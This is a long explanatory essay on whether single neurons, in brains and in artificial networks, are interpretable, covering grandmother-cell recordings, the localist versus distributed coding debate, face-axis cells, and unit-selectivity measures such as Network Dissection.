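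Bowers's point about weaker responses is harder to dismiss. The Aniston neuron averaged only 0.02 spikes in the baseline window. Five standard deviations above that was 0.82 spikes, so the effective threshold for a response was the required minimum of two spikes. Pictures of Aniston produced about five. An analysis that counts each stimulus as a response or a non-response cannot distinguish a neuron that responds equally to a hundred things from one that responds strongly to one thing and barely reaches the threshold for ninety-nine others. On Bowers's account, the second neuron could still be local.

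Plaut and McClelland complained that Bowers never defined "codes for". They thought the most plausible meaning concerned where a network stores its knowledge. If one removes the unit for "time" from the word model, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word, even though the letter units are intact. That would be a good sense in which the unit codes for the word, but selective firing, which was the evidence Bowers had, wouldn't establish it alone. Plaut and McClelland also cared much less than Thorpe about whether single neurons can be interpreted. It mattered more to them that a model's patterns of activity resemble one another in the same ways as the brain's.

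In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argued that distributed, localist and grandmother-cell coding are hard to distinguish in real data, that all three seem to lie on one continuum, and that it may be sensible to describe a code by a measure of its sparseness. Using a number is practical because it avoids an argument over a threshold. But a single sparseness scale places the place cell with unrelated fields close to the Aniston neuron, and it doesn't distinguish a set of attribute units from the four-unit dense code. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman also suggested that the brain may use distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser, invariant ones in higher areas. Their mention of invariance suggests that they, too, found sparseness alone insufficient to describe a code.

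Plaut and McClelland objected that nobody could have a neuron for each particular tulip or piece of toast. Bowers replied the same year that grandmother cells need only code for an "equivalent class of familiar things", so one cell for tulips in general would be enough unless McClelland could tell a particular tulip on his table from the others. This reduces the number of cells Bowers's theory needs, but it doesn't explain why the recorded cells respond to as many things as Waydo and colleagues estimated.

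### What nobody recorded

An experimenter cannot show a patient everything the patient knows, so any label for what a cell represents is a guess from a sample. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin use a memory model by the physicist John Hopfield to show how a small sample can mislead. The model has 1,000 neurons in 50 groups of 20. Each group represents one property of a person, and each neuron in the group represents one value of that property, so a neuron is active for about 5% of people. Although no neuron represents a particular person, many would respond to only one person if the experimenter used fewer than about 10 or 20 people as stimuli. With 15 people and equally common values, about two-thirds of the neurons that respond at all will respond to only one person. With 100 people, this falls to about 3%.

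Each Hopfield neuron can be interpreted perfectly as a property value, but the experimenter with 15 pictures would give it the wrong label. Collins and Jin describe a similar risk in the human recordings. A cell that fires for one actress might stand for a particular memory in which she appears, and would then also fire for other parts of that memory, such as the place where it happened.

The sample also misses cells that never fire during a recording, because an electrode can generally pick out a neuron only if it fires. Waydo and colleagues mention that a recording probe in one part of the hippocampus may have 120 to 140 neurons within range, while researchers typically identify between one and five per electrode. Missing the silent neurons makes the population look less selective than it is.

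A search for responsive neurons is biased against finding grandmother cells. A neuron that responds to 1% of things has about a 63% chance of responding to at least one of 100 pictures, while a neuron that responds to only one thing in 100,000 has a 0.1% chance. If a brain contained equal numbers of both, more than 600 of the less selective kind would respond for every one of the more selective kind.

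Thorpe is sympathetic to grandmother cells, but he acknowledged that the "hit rate" for finding them seems too high, which is an argument against them. An average session in Waydo and colleagues' data had 42 signals and 88 images. If each signal stood for one of 10,000 things, about 0.4 signals per session should have responded, but the average was 7.9. The researchers chose pictures that the patients were likely to know, which raises the hit rate, but familiarity alone would have to explain a twentyfold difference.

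Both observations could be right if the neurons are not all alike. Waydo and colleagues assumed that every recorded neuron had the same $a$, but their own check of the model casts some doubt on this. With $a$ at 0.54%, they expected an average session to have 15.9 responsive signals and 17.9 effective images. They found 16.4 effective images, close to the prediction, but only half the expected number of responsive signals. The responses were concentrated in fewer neurons than a single value of $a$ allows.

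Magyar and Collins tested this idea with later recordings from the same region. They supposed that a fraction $f_i$ of the neurons has sparseness $\alpha_i$, so that the probability of a neuron responding to exactly $k$ of $S$ stimuli is

$$P(k) = \sum_i f_i \binom{S}{k}\alpha_i^k(1-\alpha_i)^{S-k}.$$

A model with a single population of neurons fitted the data extremely badly. A model with two populations fitted well in the hippocampus but less well in some neighbouring areas, especially the parahippocampal cortex. In the hippocampus, 7% of the neurons responded to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responded to only 0.1%.

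The average over these two groups is about 0.28%, within the range Waydo and colleagues gave, but hardly any neuron would have a sparseness near it. The difference is clearest among neurons that respond to many pictures. If every neuron had a sparseness of 0.28%, about one in 100,000 would respond to five or more of 100 pictures, compared with about one in 120 with the two groups. The 7% would also produce two-thirds of all the responses, so they would be prominent in a recording far out of proportion to their number in the brain.

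So most neurons in the region are probably much more selective than the 50-to-150 estimate implies. This doesn't show that they are grandmother cells, because a neuron that responds to 0.1% of objects would still respond to 10 to 30 of the 10,000 to 30,000 that a person recognizes. Collins and Jin go further. They allow for the silent neurons that electrodes miss, perhaps thirty for each one reported, and conclude that the very selective cells could code for 100,000 or more categories, enough for one category per cell.

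This last step depends on what the silent neurons do. If they respond to pictures that weren't shown, including them makes the code much sparser. If they do some other job, they don't belong in the calculation. Researchers can't tell which is true from a neuron that never fired. When Waydo and colleagues removed half of the unresponsive neurons from their data, their average estimates rose from 0.54% to 0.9% and from 1.2% to 1.8%.

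### Steering a picture with four neurons

Roy's favourite evidence for cells with a meaning of their own is an experiment by Cerf and colleagues (2010). As Roy describes it, the researchers found four neurons in each patient's medial temporal lobe that responded selectively to four different images. In each trial, the patient saw one of the images as a target, then a blend of the target and one of the other three, each at 50% visibility. The patient had to bring out the target by thinking about it. Every 100 milliseconds, a computer made one image more visible and the other less, according to the neurons' firing rates. The trial ended when one image had completely replaced the other or time ran out.

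The patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%. The wrong image won in 202 trials, and the other 66 ran out of time. Roy argues that when the Aniston cell fired more, for example, the patient was in effect saying "I am thinking about" that image. He adds that the other three cells could have responded to any other objects without changing what this cell's firing meant.

The experiment shows that people can deliberately change the firing of such cells while the picture on the screen stays ambiguous, and that a computer can tell from a handful of cells which of two images they are concentrating on. This is very different from a code in which interpretation normally requires thousands of neurons.

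The experiment is weaker evidence about what the cells represent outside the game. The computer had to choose between two images that the researchers had already matched to cells, and a correct choice between two options gives at most one bit of information. A neuron that also responded to a hundred other things would have worked just as well, as long as the other image was not among them. The computer also relied on a comparison between cells, favouring an image when its cell was firing more than the cell for the other image. This comparison might only have corrected for changes in alertness or background firing, but the experiment doesn't show that one cell would have been enough.

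### Recordings of larger populations

Later studies have recorded many more neurons and often decoded them together. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 signals from 25 patients who viewed 100 images in ten categories. A classifier trained on the population's responses to identify the categories could also classify new images. In a more recent study, *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, a decoding model for five visual categories used 721 hippocampal neurons from 24 people. The model used a broad share of the neurons in each person, but used each neuron's activity at only a few moments. A label for such a neuron might have to include when it fired as well as whether it fired.

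Successful decoding from a population of neurons doesn't show that the individual neurons are uninterpretable. A neuron that responded only to one particular dog would help a classifier recognise "animal", and so would a neuron that responded to a dog, a bridge and a hat.

Memory studies have also found new signs of sparse coding without identifying concept cells. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* explains that if a few neurons respond strongly to a few remembered items, the pooled spike counts for repeated items should include a few extreme values that are missing for new items, so their distribution should be more skewed. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* reports this skew in the hippocampus and in no other region tested. It appeared only for items that people later remembered and that had raised a neuron's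 firing from low to high when first seen. This is fairly direct evidence that the hippocampus stores individual memories sparsely, but the skew would be the same whether each of the strongly responding neurons took part in one memory or in several unrelated ones.

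## Interpretable as what? How the answer depends on the concepts allowed

A neuron that takes part in several memories is hard to label if the memories are unrelated, and easy to label if they all involve the same person. Firing rates alone don't determine which things count as related, so somebody has to decide. That decision affects whether a code counts as local, since the semi-local code's red unit is local for colours but distributed for coloured shapes. The main objection to Thorpe's criterion is that if a code is local only relative to a set of entities, and nobody can say which set is right, then whether it is local depends as much on the observer's vocabulary as on the network.

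### Letters in a model of reading

The most common example in this dispute is the interactive activation model, McClelland and Rumelhart's model of word recognition. The bottom of its three layers has units for the strokes that make up letters, at each of four positions in a word. The middle layer has one unit for each letter at each position, or 104 units for the English alphabet. The top layer has one unit per word. When the input is "time", the units for T in first place, I in second, M in third and E in fourth become active, and together they activate the unit for "time".

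Plaut and McClelland asked for more careful language than the usual description of this model as localist. Its letter layer is local relative to letters, since each letter in each position has its own unit, but distributed relative to words. Four units represent "time", and the unit for an initial T also helps represent "tree", "toad" and any other word in the model that begins with T.

In his 2009 article, Bowers denied that the letter layer has distributed representations of words. He would have accepted a pattern across the letter units as one only if it could support the same or similar functions as the word unit. He distinguished between coding for something and responding to it, and on that distinction the initial-T unit responds when "time" appears but codes only for T. Plaut and McClelland thought this view was plainly wrong as a claim about activity. The retina contains all the relevant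 information about an object in view but can't support recognition without later visual areas, so they saw no reason why a pattern at one level should perform the functions of the next.

Roy accepted that the letter layer has the structure of a distributed code, since each word uses many letters and each letter appears in many words. But he attributed that structure to the model as a whole and said that the units were still localist because each has its own meaning. This fits Thorpe's wording well, because an observer who sees the initial-T unit active knows that the word begins with T, whatever else the unit helps to represent.

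However, Roy's evidence that the units have a meaning is their labels, which McClelland and Rumelhart wrote when they built the model. Neurons and units in trained networks come without labels, so the observer has to propose them and needs some rule about which ones are acceptable.

### Where to stop dividing toast

Plaut and McClelland use tulips and toast to argue that a localist has no good place to stop adding units. Somebody's grandmother is the easy case, because she is one person whom the observer sees repeatedly. But Bowers saw his breakfast toast of 28 February 2009 only once, so he must have recognised it from experience with other slices. A localist can reply that the unit stands for a class, just as the "time" unit stands for every printed instance of the word.

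A localist has to say which classes have units. Slices of toast, for example, vary in their bread, slicing and toasting, and in whether they have butter, jam or Marmite on them. Plaut and McClelland argued that however finely the theorist divides these classes, slices that share a unit will differ in some way that matters in some context. If every slice ever eaten has its own unit, recognising a new slice will take contributions from many of those units, and they didn't think such an account was still localist. In their own account, similar slices have overlapping patterns of activity, and experience adjusts the overlap according to which differences matter.

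Bowers replied that one unit could serve for tulips in general, and suggested that each tulip's vividness might come from the particular set of neurons active across all levels of the visual hierarchy. A single unit would then identify the flower as a tulip, while its exact appearance would depend on many units. That seems sensible, although it leaves a fair amount of the representation distributed.

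The toast argument is a stronger objection to localist theories of recognition than to Thorpe's criterion. A toast unit that ignores the jam is still interpretable, just as a red unit that ignores shape is. But the argument does show that there is no natural list of "things", so people who all demand one unit per thing can disagree about the same cell. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, counted cells for whole categories as grandmother cells, including neurons in the mouse hippocampus that fire when the mouse sees a nest or a bed. A reader of Bowers's post, who had written for a special issue on grandmother cells, argued instead that a person's grandmother is a single thing, so a cell that responds to a category, however narrow, is by definition not a grandmother cell.

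In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, Page (2017) lets theorists choose the type of entity according to their interests. He defines a model as localist with respect to faces, for example, if every familiar face has at least one unit that responds maximally to it, which allows for redundant copies. Once the type is fixed, a model either meets this condition or doesn't, so Page sees no need for the term "semi-localist". He accepts that whether a model is localist depends on the type chosen.

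Thorpe's definition also includes units whose activity an observer could not always interpret directly. He imagines a cell that responds maximally to his great-aunt, less strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell codes for neither his grandmother nor Giant Haystacks, but an observer could still tell from its activity which of the two was present.

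Page used this example to dispute Abbott, Rolls and Tovee's 1996 conclusion that the code for faces in monkeys was "truly distributed". They had recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons and found that the number of faces they could distinguish from the responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Page reported the same pattern in a simulated network that was localist by his definition. His result weakens the case for using such growth to distinguish local from distributed codes, because graded local units also carry information about faces similar to the ones they represent.

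However, if an observer watches only the great-aunt cell, moderate activity could mean the grandmother or perhaps a poor view of the great-aunt. The observer would have to check whether some other cell was more active. So under Thorpe's wording, a unit that is localist by Page's definition may be directly interpretable only when its activity is near its maximum.

### If every set is a concept

In *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, Spratling and Johnson (2004) went further than Plaut and McClelland. They argued that under Thorpe's definition, anyone can turn a distributed code into a local one by inventing words for the stimuli that its units prefer. They compared a grandmother cell with one bit of ASCII, the standard computer code for letters and digits. The bit is on for several characters and the cell is active for many views of one woman, but only the collection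 of views has a familiar name.

They concluded that the definition is at best arbitrary and at worst wrong, since people call some codes distributed even though every unit stands for a meaningful part. They preferred to apply "local" and "distributed" to the representation of individual stimuli. With one unit per letter, the same network represents "a" locally but represents "a" and "b" shown together in a distributed way. This helps to explain why Spratling complained in *Local versus distributed* that the two terms made a poor taxonomy.

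The sixteen coloured shapes show roughly how large the problem is. The count and definitions below are an illustration and do not come from any of these authors.

Let $X$ be the set of stimuli, and let $S$ be the subset for which an on-off unit is active. Let the *concept family* $F$ be the collection of subsets of $X$ that the observer accepts as concepts. A unit is interpretable relative to $F$ if $S$ is in $F$. If $F$ contains every subset of $X$, all units are interpretable and Thorpe's criterion excludes none of them. If $F$ contains only the sixteen single-stimulus sets, even the red unit is not interpretable.

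Now take a unit that is active for exactly eight of the sixteen stimuli. The number of sets it could be active for is

$$\binom{16}{8} = 12{,}870.$$

Six of these are pairs of colours, such as "red or green", and six are pairs of shapes. An observer who accepts only those twelve would find about one such set in a thousand interpretable, while one who accepts every set would find them all interpretable.

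Small additions to the family of allowed concepts can change whether a unit counts as interpretable. The eight stimuli for unit 1 of the high-distributed code seemed to have nothing in common, but a rule picks them out. The unit is active when exactly one of two statements is true: (1) the colour is red or green; (2) the shape is a circle or a square. Some observers might accept that rule as a concept, while others would call it only a formula.

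An invented word for an arbitrary set still has to be defined. Specifying which of the 12,870 sets it refers to takes about 13.7 bits, nearly one bit per stimulus, so the definition is hardly shorter than a list. Specifying one of the twelve pairs takes about 3.6 bits. A list also can't be used to predict responses to stimuli that aren't on it, whereas the label "red or green" implies that the unit will respond to a red star.

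One reasonable rule is to accept a concept only if it is much shorter to state than a list of its members and correctly predicts the unit's response to new stimuli. By this rule, some of Spratling and Johnson's invented words are better than others. The choice is still not objective, because what counts as short depends on the observer's starting vocabulary.

### Precision and recall

Real units rarely match a concept exactly, so it helps to have a graded measure. For a concept $C$,

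$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|C|}.$$

If the stimuli are equally likely, *precision* is the probability that the concept is present when the unit is active, and *recall* is the probability that the unit is active when the concept is present. Both equal 1 only if $S$ and $C$ are the same set. The observer can set a threshold, such as 0.9, and call a unit interpretable relative to $F$ if its precision and recall both reach the threshold for some concept in $F$.

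| Unit | Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| red-triangle unit, local code | red triangle | 1 | 1 |
| red-triangle unit, local code | red | 1 | 0.25 |
| red unit, semi-local code | red | 1 | 1 |
| red unit, semi-local code | red triangle | 0.25 | 1 |
| unit A, semi-distributed code | green | 0.5 | 1 |
| unit A, semi-distributed code | red or green | 1 | 1 |
| unit 1, high-distributed code | red | 0.25 | 0.5 |

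Thorpe's observer, who tries to tell from an active unit what is present, mostly needs precision. When the red-triangle unit is active, the observer can safely say that something red is in view. The unit's low recall for red is a problem only when it is inactive, since something red may still be in view. Unit 1's precision of 0.25 for red is no better than chance, because a quarter of all the stimuli are red.

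Precision also depends on which stimuli the experimenter shows. Suppose a neuron fires for every picture of a dog and for 1% of other pictures. If half of the pictures are dogs, its precision for "dog" is 99%. If one picture in a thousand is a dog, its precision is 9%, although the neuron behaves the same way.

Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, asked whether something similar might explain a disagreement about how monkeys' inferior temporal cortex codes faces. Rolls and his colleagues had concluded that the code was distributed, and Young and Yamane (1992) that it was sparse. The two groups had used different stimuli.

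Plaut and McClelland raised a related doubt about the most selective of Young and Yamane's 850 neurons, which responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. The neuron might have responded to the first face as a whole, or to a part of it that the other faces lacked. If only one of the 27 people had bushy eyebrows, "this man" and "bushy eyebrows" would cover the same stimuli, so they would have the same precision and recall. The experimenter would have to vary the face systematically to tell them apart.

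### No name, or no fixed meaning

A unit could fail Thorpe's test because nobody can name what it stands for, or because what its activity implies changes with the other units. It can fail in one of these ways without failing in the other. Roy ruled out both by requiring a localist cell to have a meaning that does not depend on other cells.

The earlier unit that was active for the cup, the key and the shoe has no good name. But seeing that it is active never makes the cup less likely, whatever the other units are doing.

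A pair of units can instead represent colour through an *exclusive-or*, a rule that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The four stimuli are large red, small red, large green and small green objects, all equally likely. Unit P is active for large objects. Unit Q is active for objects that are red or large, but not both.

| Stimulus | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| small green | 0 | 0 |
| small red | 0 | 1 |
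| large green | 1 | 1 |
| large red | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the observer wants to know the colour and sees only that Q is active. The object is small and red or large and green, so each colour still has a probability of one half. The same is true if Q is silent, and P alone gives no information about colour either. With both units visible, only one stimulus remains. In bits,

$$I(\text{colour};P) = 0, \qquad I(\text{colour};Q) = 0, \qquad I(\text{colour};P,Q) = 1.$$

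An active Q means red when P is silent and green when P is active, so the observer has to reverse the reading of Q depending on P. An investigator who checked each unit separately for any relation to colour would find none, and might conclude that the network doesn't represent colour.

P has an obvious name, "large", so a unit that is local for size can also be part of a distributed code for colour. Q has a name too if the observer accepts "red or large but not both" as a concept, but the observer still needs P to work out the colour.

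This partly answers Spratling and Johnson. Inventing a word can give any unit a name, but it can't make Q alone indicate colour. Once the observer decides that colour matters, perhaps because the animal's behaviour depends on it, Q's dependence on P is a fact about the network. But the observer still has to choose the attribute, so interpretability remains relative to that choice.

Most of the dependence in the earlier codes was milder than this. In the semi-distributed code, we need unit B as well as unit A to name the colour, but activity in A is never evidence against green.

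### Face cells that follow an axis

The dispute over face cells in monkeys was partly about whether the cells represent individual faces, and it raises the question of what counts as a concept in a real brain. In *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded from macaques' face patches, areas of the visual cortex where many cells respond more to faces than to other objects. They described each face as a point in a "face space" with 50 dimensions, half for shape and half for appearance (The Scientist, *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*). The shape dimensions described the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, and the appearance dimensions described the face's texture independently of its shape.

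Chang and Tsao found that a cell's firing rate was proportional to a face's position along a single axis in this space. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the relation as

$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c_0,$$

where $r$ is the cell's response, $\mathbf{f}$ lists the features of the face, $\mathbf{c}$ gives the direction of the cell's preferred axis and $c_0$ is a constant.

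A single cell like this doesn't identify a face, because different faces can produce the same response. Suppose that $\mathbf{c}$ gives nose width a weight of 2, eye size a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. A face with a nose width of 3 and an eye size of 1 adds 7 to the response, and so does a face with a nose width of 1 and an eye size of 5. The lips make no difference, as with the cell tuned to noses and eyes in Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece*. In a space of 50 dimensions, one cell's firing rate fixes the face's position in one direction and leaves the other 49 free. But Chang and Tsao could combine the responses of many cells, about 200 according to Bowers, to work out which face the monkey had seen.

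Chang and Tsao presented their result as refuting the assumption that single face cells encode individual faces. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) replied in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* that experiments with unfamiliar stimuli are irrelevant to the grandmother-cell hypothesis, which is about how people and animals recognise familiar things. The hypothesis therefore doesn't predict that a macaque will have a cell for a human stranger. In his post, Bowers also objected to Tsao's remark in an interview that the brain doesn't have enough cells for the world's six billion people, because a person is familiar with far fewer faces than that.

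Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary also titled *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, agreed that Chang and Tsao had attacked a straw man, but for a different reason. They thought that their field had never taken seriously the idea of one neuron for one face. Neuroscientists had proposed population codes for faces long before Chang and Tsao's paper. Bowers welcomed some of Rossion and Taubert's criticisms but complained that they, too, dismissed grandmother cells without considering the serious version.

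Bowers and his co-authors are right about what the experiment can rule out. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* acknowledges that researchers had examined the axis code only for unfamiliar faces, and it compares the cells' responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces. Responses to familiar faces were lower on average at long latencies but still varied greatly from face to face. This variation alone can't distinguish an axis cell from Page's great-aunt cell, since both would respond in different degrees to different faces.

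### Is an axis an interpretation?

The reply about familiarity doesn't undermine Chang and Tsao's positive finding. For the faces they tested, an observer could tell from one cell's firing rate alone how far along the cell's axis a face lay, because a higher rate always meant further along that axis. So although the cell is part of a distributed code for identities, it looks local relative to positions on axes.

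Any unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs has an axis, because the weights define one. If every direction counts as a concept, then every such unit is interpretable, just as every on-off unit is interpretable if every set of inputs counts. Chang and Tsao discovered that the face cells behave this way. The cells could instead have responded to small clusters of similar faces, or differently in different parts of the space. The discovery doesn't show that each axis corresponds to anything a person would name. Tsao told The Scientist that the neurons were doing "something more abstract" than coding for specific identities.

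An axis fits the rule suggested above for accepting concepts well. Fifty weights and a constant are enough to predict a cell's response to any face in the space, so the description is much shorter than a list of faces and applies to new ones. But the axis may have no name, and whether it then counts as an interpretation depends on what the observer wants it for. The weights are enough for a researcher who wants to predict the cell's response or reconstruct a face from many cells, but an unlabelled list of 50 numbers is little help to someone who wants a readable catalogue of what the cells stand for.

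*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* extends the idea beyond faces, to visual area V4. It describes each neuron that isn't sparse by an axis between the images that activate it most and least. A label for such a neuron has to cover both ends, since low activity is informative too. The paper leaves open whether the neurons share a small set of axes. If they did, the observer would have far fewer meanings to learn.

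### Neurons for people who look alike

Some human neurons follow neither an axis nor a single identity. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. They found 155 neurons that responded selectively to particular people, of which 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several, about 2.5 on average. If the concept family contains only the 50 people, the 102 neurons fail Thorpe's criterion.

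Cao and colleagues then used an artificial face-recognition network to arrange the photographs on a map by visual similarity. They looked for regions of the map where a neuron fired more than it would if its responses were shuffled among the photographs. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the people the neuron responded to fell in the same region. Faces within a region shared a combination of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness.

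Five patients also rated how closely related they thought the celebrities were, so conceptual association could serve as another kind of label. Bill and Hillary Clinton, for example, are associated for reasons that have little to do with appearance. In an analysis of 62 of the neurons, 16 responded to people who looked alike, 6 to people who were conceptually related, 21 to people who were both, and 19 to people who were neither. None of the 62 would have a label if identities were the only concepts allowed. Adding visual similarity gives 37 of them a label, and adding conceptual association raises the total to 43.

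Adding more kinds of relation would probably supply labels for some of the other 19, which is why the toast argument is worrying. If the researcher can choose the relation after seeing the responses, some label will nearly always be available. Cao and colleagues had better evidence, because they built the map from the photographs without using any neural responses, and the regions they identified predicted how the neurons would respond to new faces.

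### When the axis reverses

A cell's preferred axis is a stable interpretation of the cell only if that axis stays the same. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing macaques 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects. They placed all the images in one 60-dimensional space derived from an artificial image-recognition network, then calculated each cell's preferred axis separately from the objects and from the faces.

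The axes calculated from objects and from faces were essentially uncorrelated, though they should have agreed if each cell had one fixed axis. The axes calculated from objects mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, so a stronger response to an object meant that the object was more face-like in these features. The axes calculated from faces pointed in many directions. One cell's two axes pointed in opposite directions in the two main dimensions of the space.

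The timing explained much of the difference. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis was aligned with the object axis. It then moved away, in a shift that took less than 20 milliseconds across the population. For other objects, the axis stayed the same throughout. In the face patch that Shi and colleagues analysed in most detail, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their direction in the two main dimensions, and new tuning to finer facial features emerged at the same time. The researchers propose that the cells first help to detect a face and then help to identify it.

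These cells resemble Q in the exclusive-or example. In the main dimensions, a high firing rate can indicate one direction for an object and the opposite direction for a face. To interpret a single cell, an observer therefore has to know whether an object or a face is in view and, for a face, how much time has passed. The observer could get the category from other cells. An observer who knows both the category and the time can still read the cell along an axis, but Thorpe's observer, who sees only one unit, can't tell which axis to use.

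## How is a unit in an artificial network tested, and what did image networks show?

Artificial networks avoid some of the problems that made the brain recordings hard to interpret. An investigator can read every unit, including the silent ones, and can show the network a million images instead of a hundred. Masquelier and Kheradpisheh (2018) point out in *Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns* that this allows a much more rigorous test than electrodes do. Their definition of localist coding is close to Thorpe's.

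The output layer of a network trained to classify images hardly needs a test. It usually has one unit per category, and training pushes each unit to respond most strongly to its own category, so the output code is local by design. The hidden layers between input and output can use any code, and their units have no labels.

Most of the image networks in this literature are convolutional, so each filter responds to the same pattern at every position in the image. A filter therefore produces a map of activities rather than a single number. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, note that researchers disagree about whether "neuron" should mean the whole filter or one position in its map. Most interpretability studies treat the filter as the unit.

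### From looking at images to scoring a unit

The simplest test, and the usual one, is to look at the images that activate a unit most. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported that networks trained only to recognise scenes had developed units that responded to objects in those scenes. They took the 60 images that activated a unit most and asked people what the patches responsible for the activation showed. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the unit had a precision of 50/60, or 0.83. Zhou and colleagues called any unit with a precision above 0.75 an object detector.

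An investigator can also synthesise an image that the unit prefers. Feucht and Bau trace this method, *activation maximisation*, to work by Dumitru Erhan in 2009. If $h(x)$ is the unit's activity for image $x$, the method looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x),$$

where fixing the size $\rho$ of the image stops the search from simply turning up every pixel. The computer starts from an arbitrary image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit, makes the changes that raise its activity, and repeats. In a network trained on handwritten digits, units in early layers produced lines and curves, and units in late layers produced whole digits. On photographs, the plain method tends to produce noise that nobody can recognise, so later versions search only among the images that a second, image-generating network can make.

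Somebody still has to look at the result and name it. With a labelled collection, an investigator can instead calculate a score, and there are several to choose from. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared many of them on the same units. An invented unit shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a collection has 10,000 images, of which 100 show teapots, and the unit responds like this:

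| Unit's activity | Teapots | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 51 | 495 |
| 0 | 30 | 9,404 |

Of the 20 images that activate the unit most, 19 are teapots. Its precision among these images is 0.95, well above the 0.75 required to count as a teapot detector.

A *class-selectivity index* compares average activities. If $\mu_A$ is the unit's mean activity for category $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its mean for everything else, the index is

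$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}.$$

The teapots average 3.76 and the other images about 0.20, which gives 0.90 out of a possible 1.

The strict localist test requires every teapot image to activate the unit more than any non-teapot image does. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) subtract the unit's highest activation for an image outside the category from its lowest activation for an image in the category. For the teapot unit, the result is 0 − 8 = −8, so the unit fails badly.

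Two other scores fall between these extremes. *Recall at perfect precision* is the share of teapots that activate the unit more than every non-teapot does, which is 10 out of 100, or 0.10. *Informedness* is recall plus specificity minus 1, calculated at the threshold that gives the highest value. Specificity is the share of non-teapots that fall below the threshold. At a threshold of 4, recall is 0.70 and specificity is 0.95, so informedness is 0.65.

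At that threshold, 566 images activate the unit, and 496 of them, or 88%, are not teapots. Those 496 are only 5% of all the non-teapots. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and they differ so much because the collection has 99 other images for every teapot.

The unit's level of activity determines what Thorpe's observer can conclude. An activity of 10 always means a teapot, while an activity of 4 means a teapot only about 9% of the time.

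The scores can't be ranked from lenient to strict, either. A unit that is active for a single teapot and nothing else has a perfect class-selectivity index of 1, even though it doesn't respond to the other 99 teapots. A unit whose activity is 1.1 for every teapot and 1.0 for everything else passes the strict localist test, but its index is only about 0.05.

### Small networks that pass the strict test

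Some units in trained networks pass the strict test. In a 2018 study, Gale and colleagues made 500 artificial inputs, each a string of 500 ones and zeros, in ten classes of 50. All members of a class shared a block of 50 ones in the same place. The other 450 digits were random, and a third of them were ones. The network had one hidden layer, and its standard version used a distributed output code for the classes so that local output units couldn't induce local units in the hidden layer. The researchers trained the network until it classified every input correctly, then tested every hidden unit on every input.

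Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units passed. Chance can't explain even one of them, because a unit that ranked the 500 inputs at random would put the 50 members of a given class in the top 50 places less than once in $10^{69}$ tries.

Some units were "selectively off", meaning they were less active for every member of a class than for any input outside it. An observer can interpret such a unit as easily as an ordinary local one, because low activity indicates that the class is present.

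Fewer local units appeared as the researchers randomly changed more of the ones in the shared block to zeros, and none appeared once they had changed about 40%. Local hidden units also became rare when the output layer had one unit per class. Gale and colleagues therefore thought that deep image classifiers, which have such outputs, were unlikely to have local units in the layer just before the output.

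They also varied *dropout*, a training technique that randomly disables a fraction of the units at each step. The average number of local units was 18 without dropout, 16 when it disabled 20% of the units, 35 at 70% and 74 at 90%. With only ten classes, 74 local units must include many that stand for the same class, like the ten units for red. The usual dropout rates, 20% to 50%, made little difference.

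Unlike photographs, these inputs were built with a simple shortcut for each class. The study shows that ordinary training can produce units that are local by the strictest definition, but it provides little evidence of how many to expect in a network that classifies photographs.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested image networks against a large, fixed set of concepts. They combined several labelled image collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. In most of its images, people had marked which pixels belonged to each concept.

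For each unit, the method first finds the activity level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It then enlarges the unit's map to the size of the image and marks the region above that level. If $M$ is the set of all the pixels marked for the unit and $L$ is the set of pixels labelled with a concept, the score is their *intersection over union*:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

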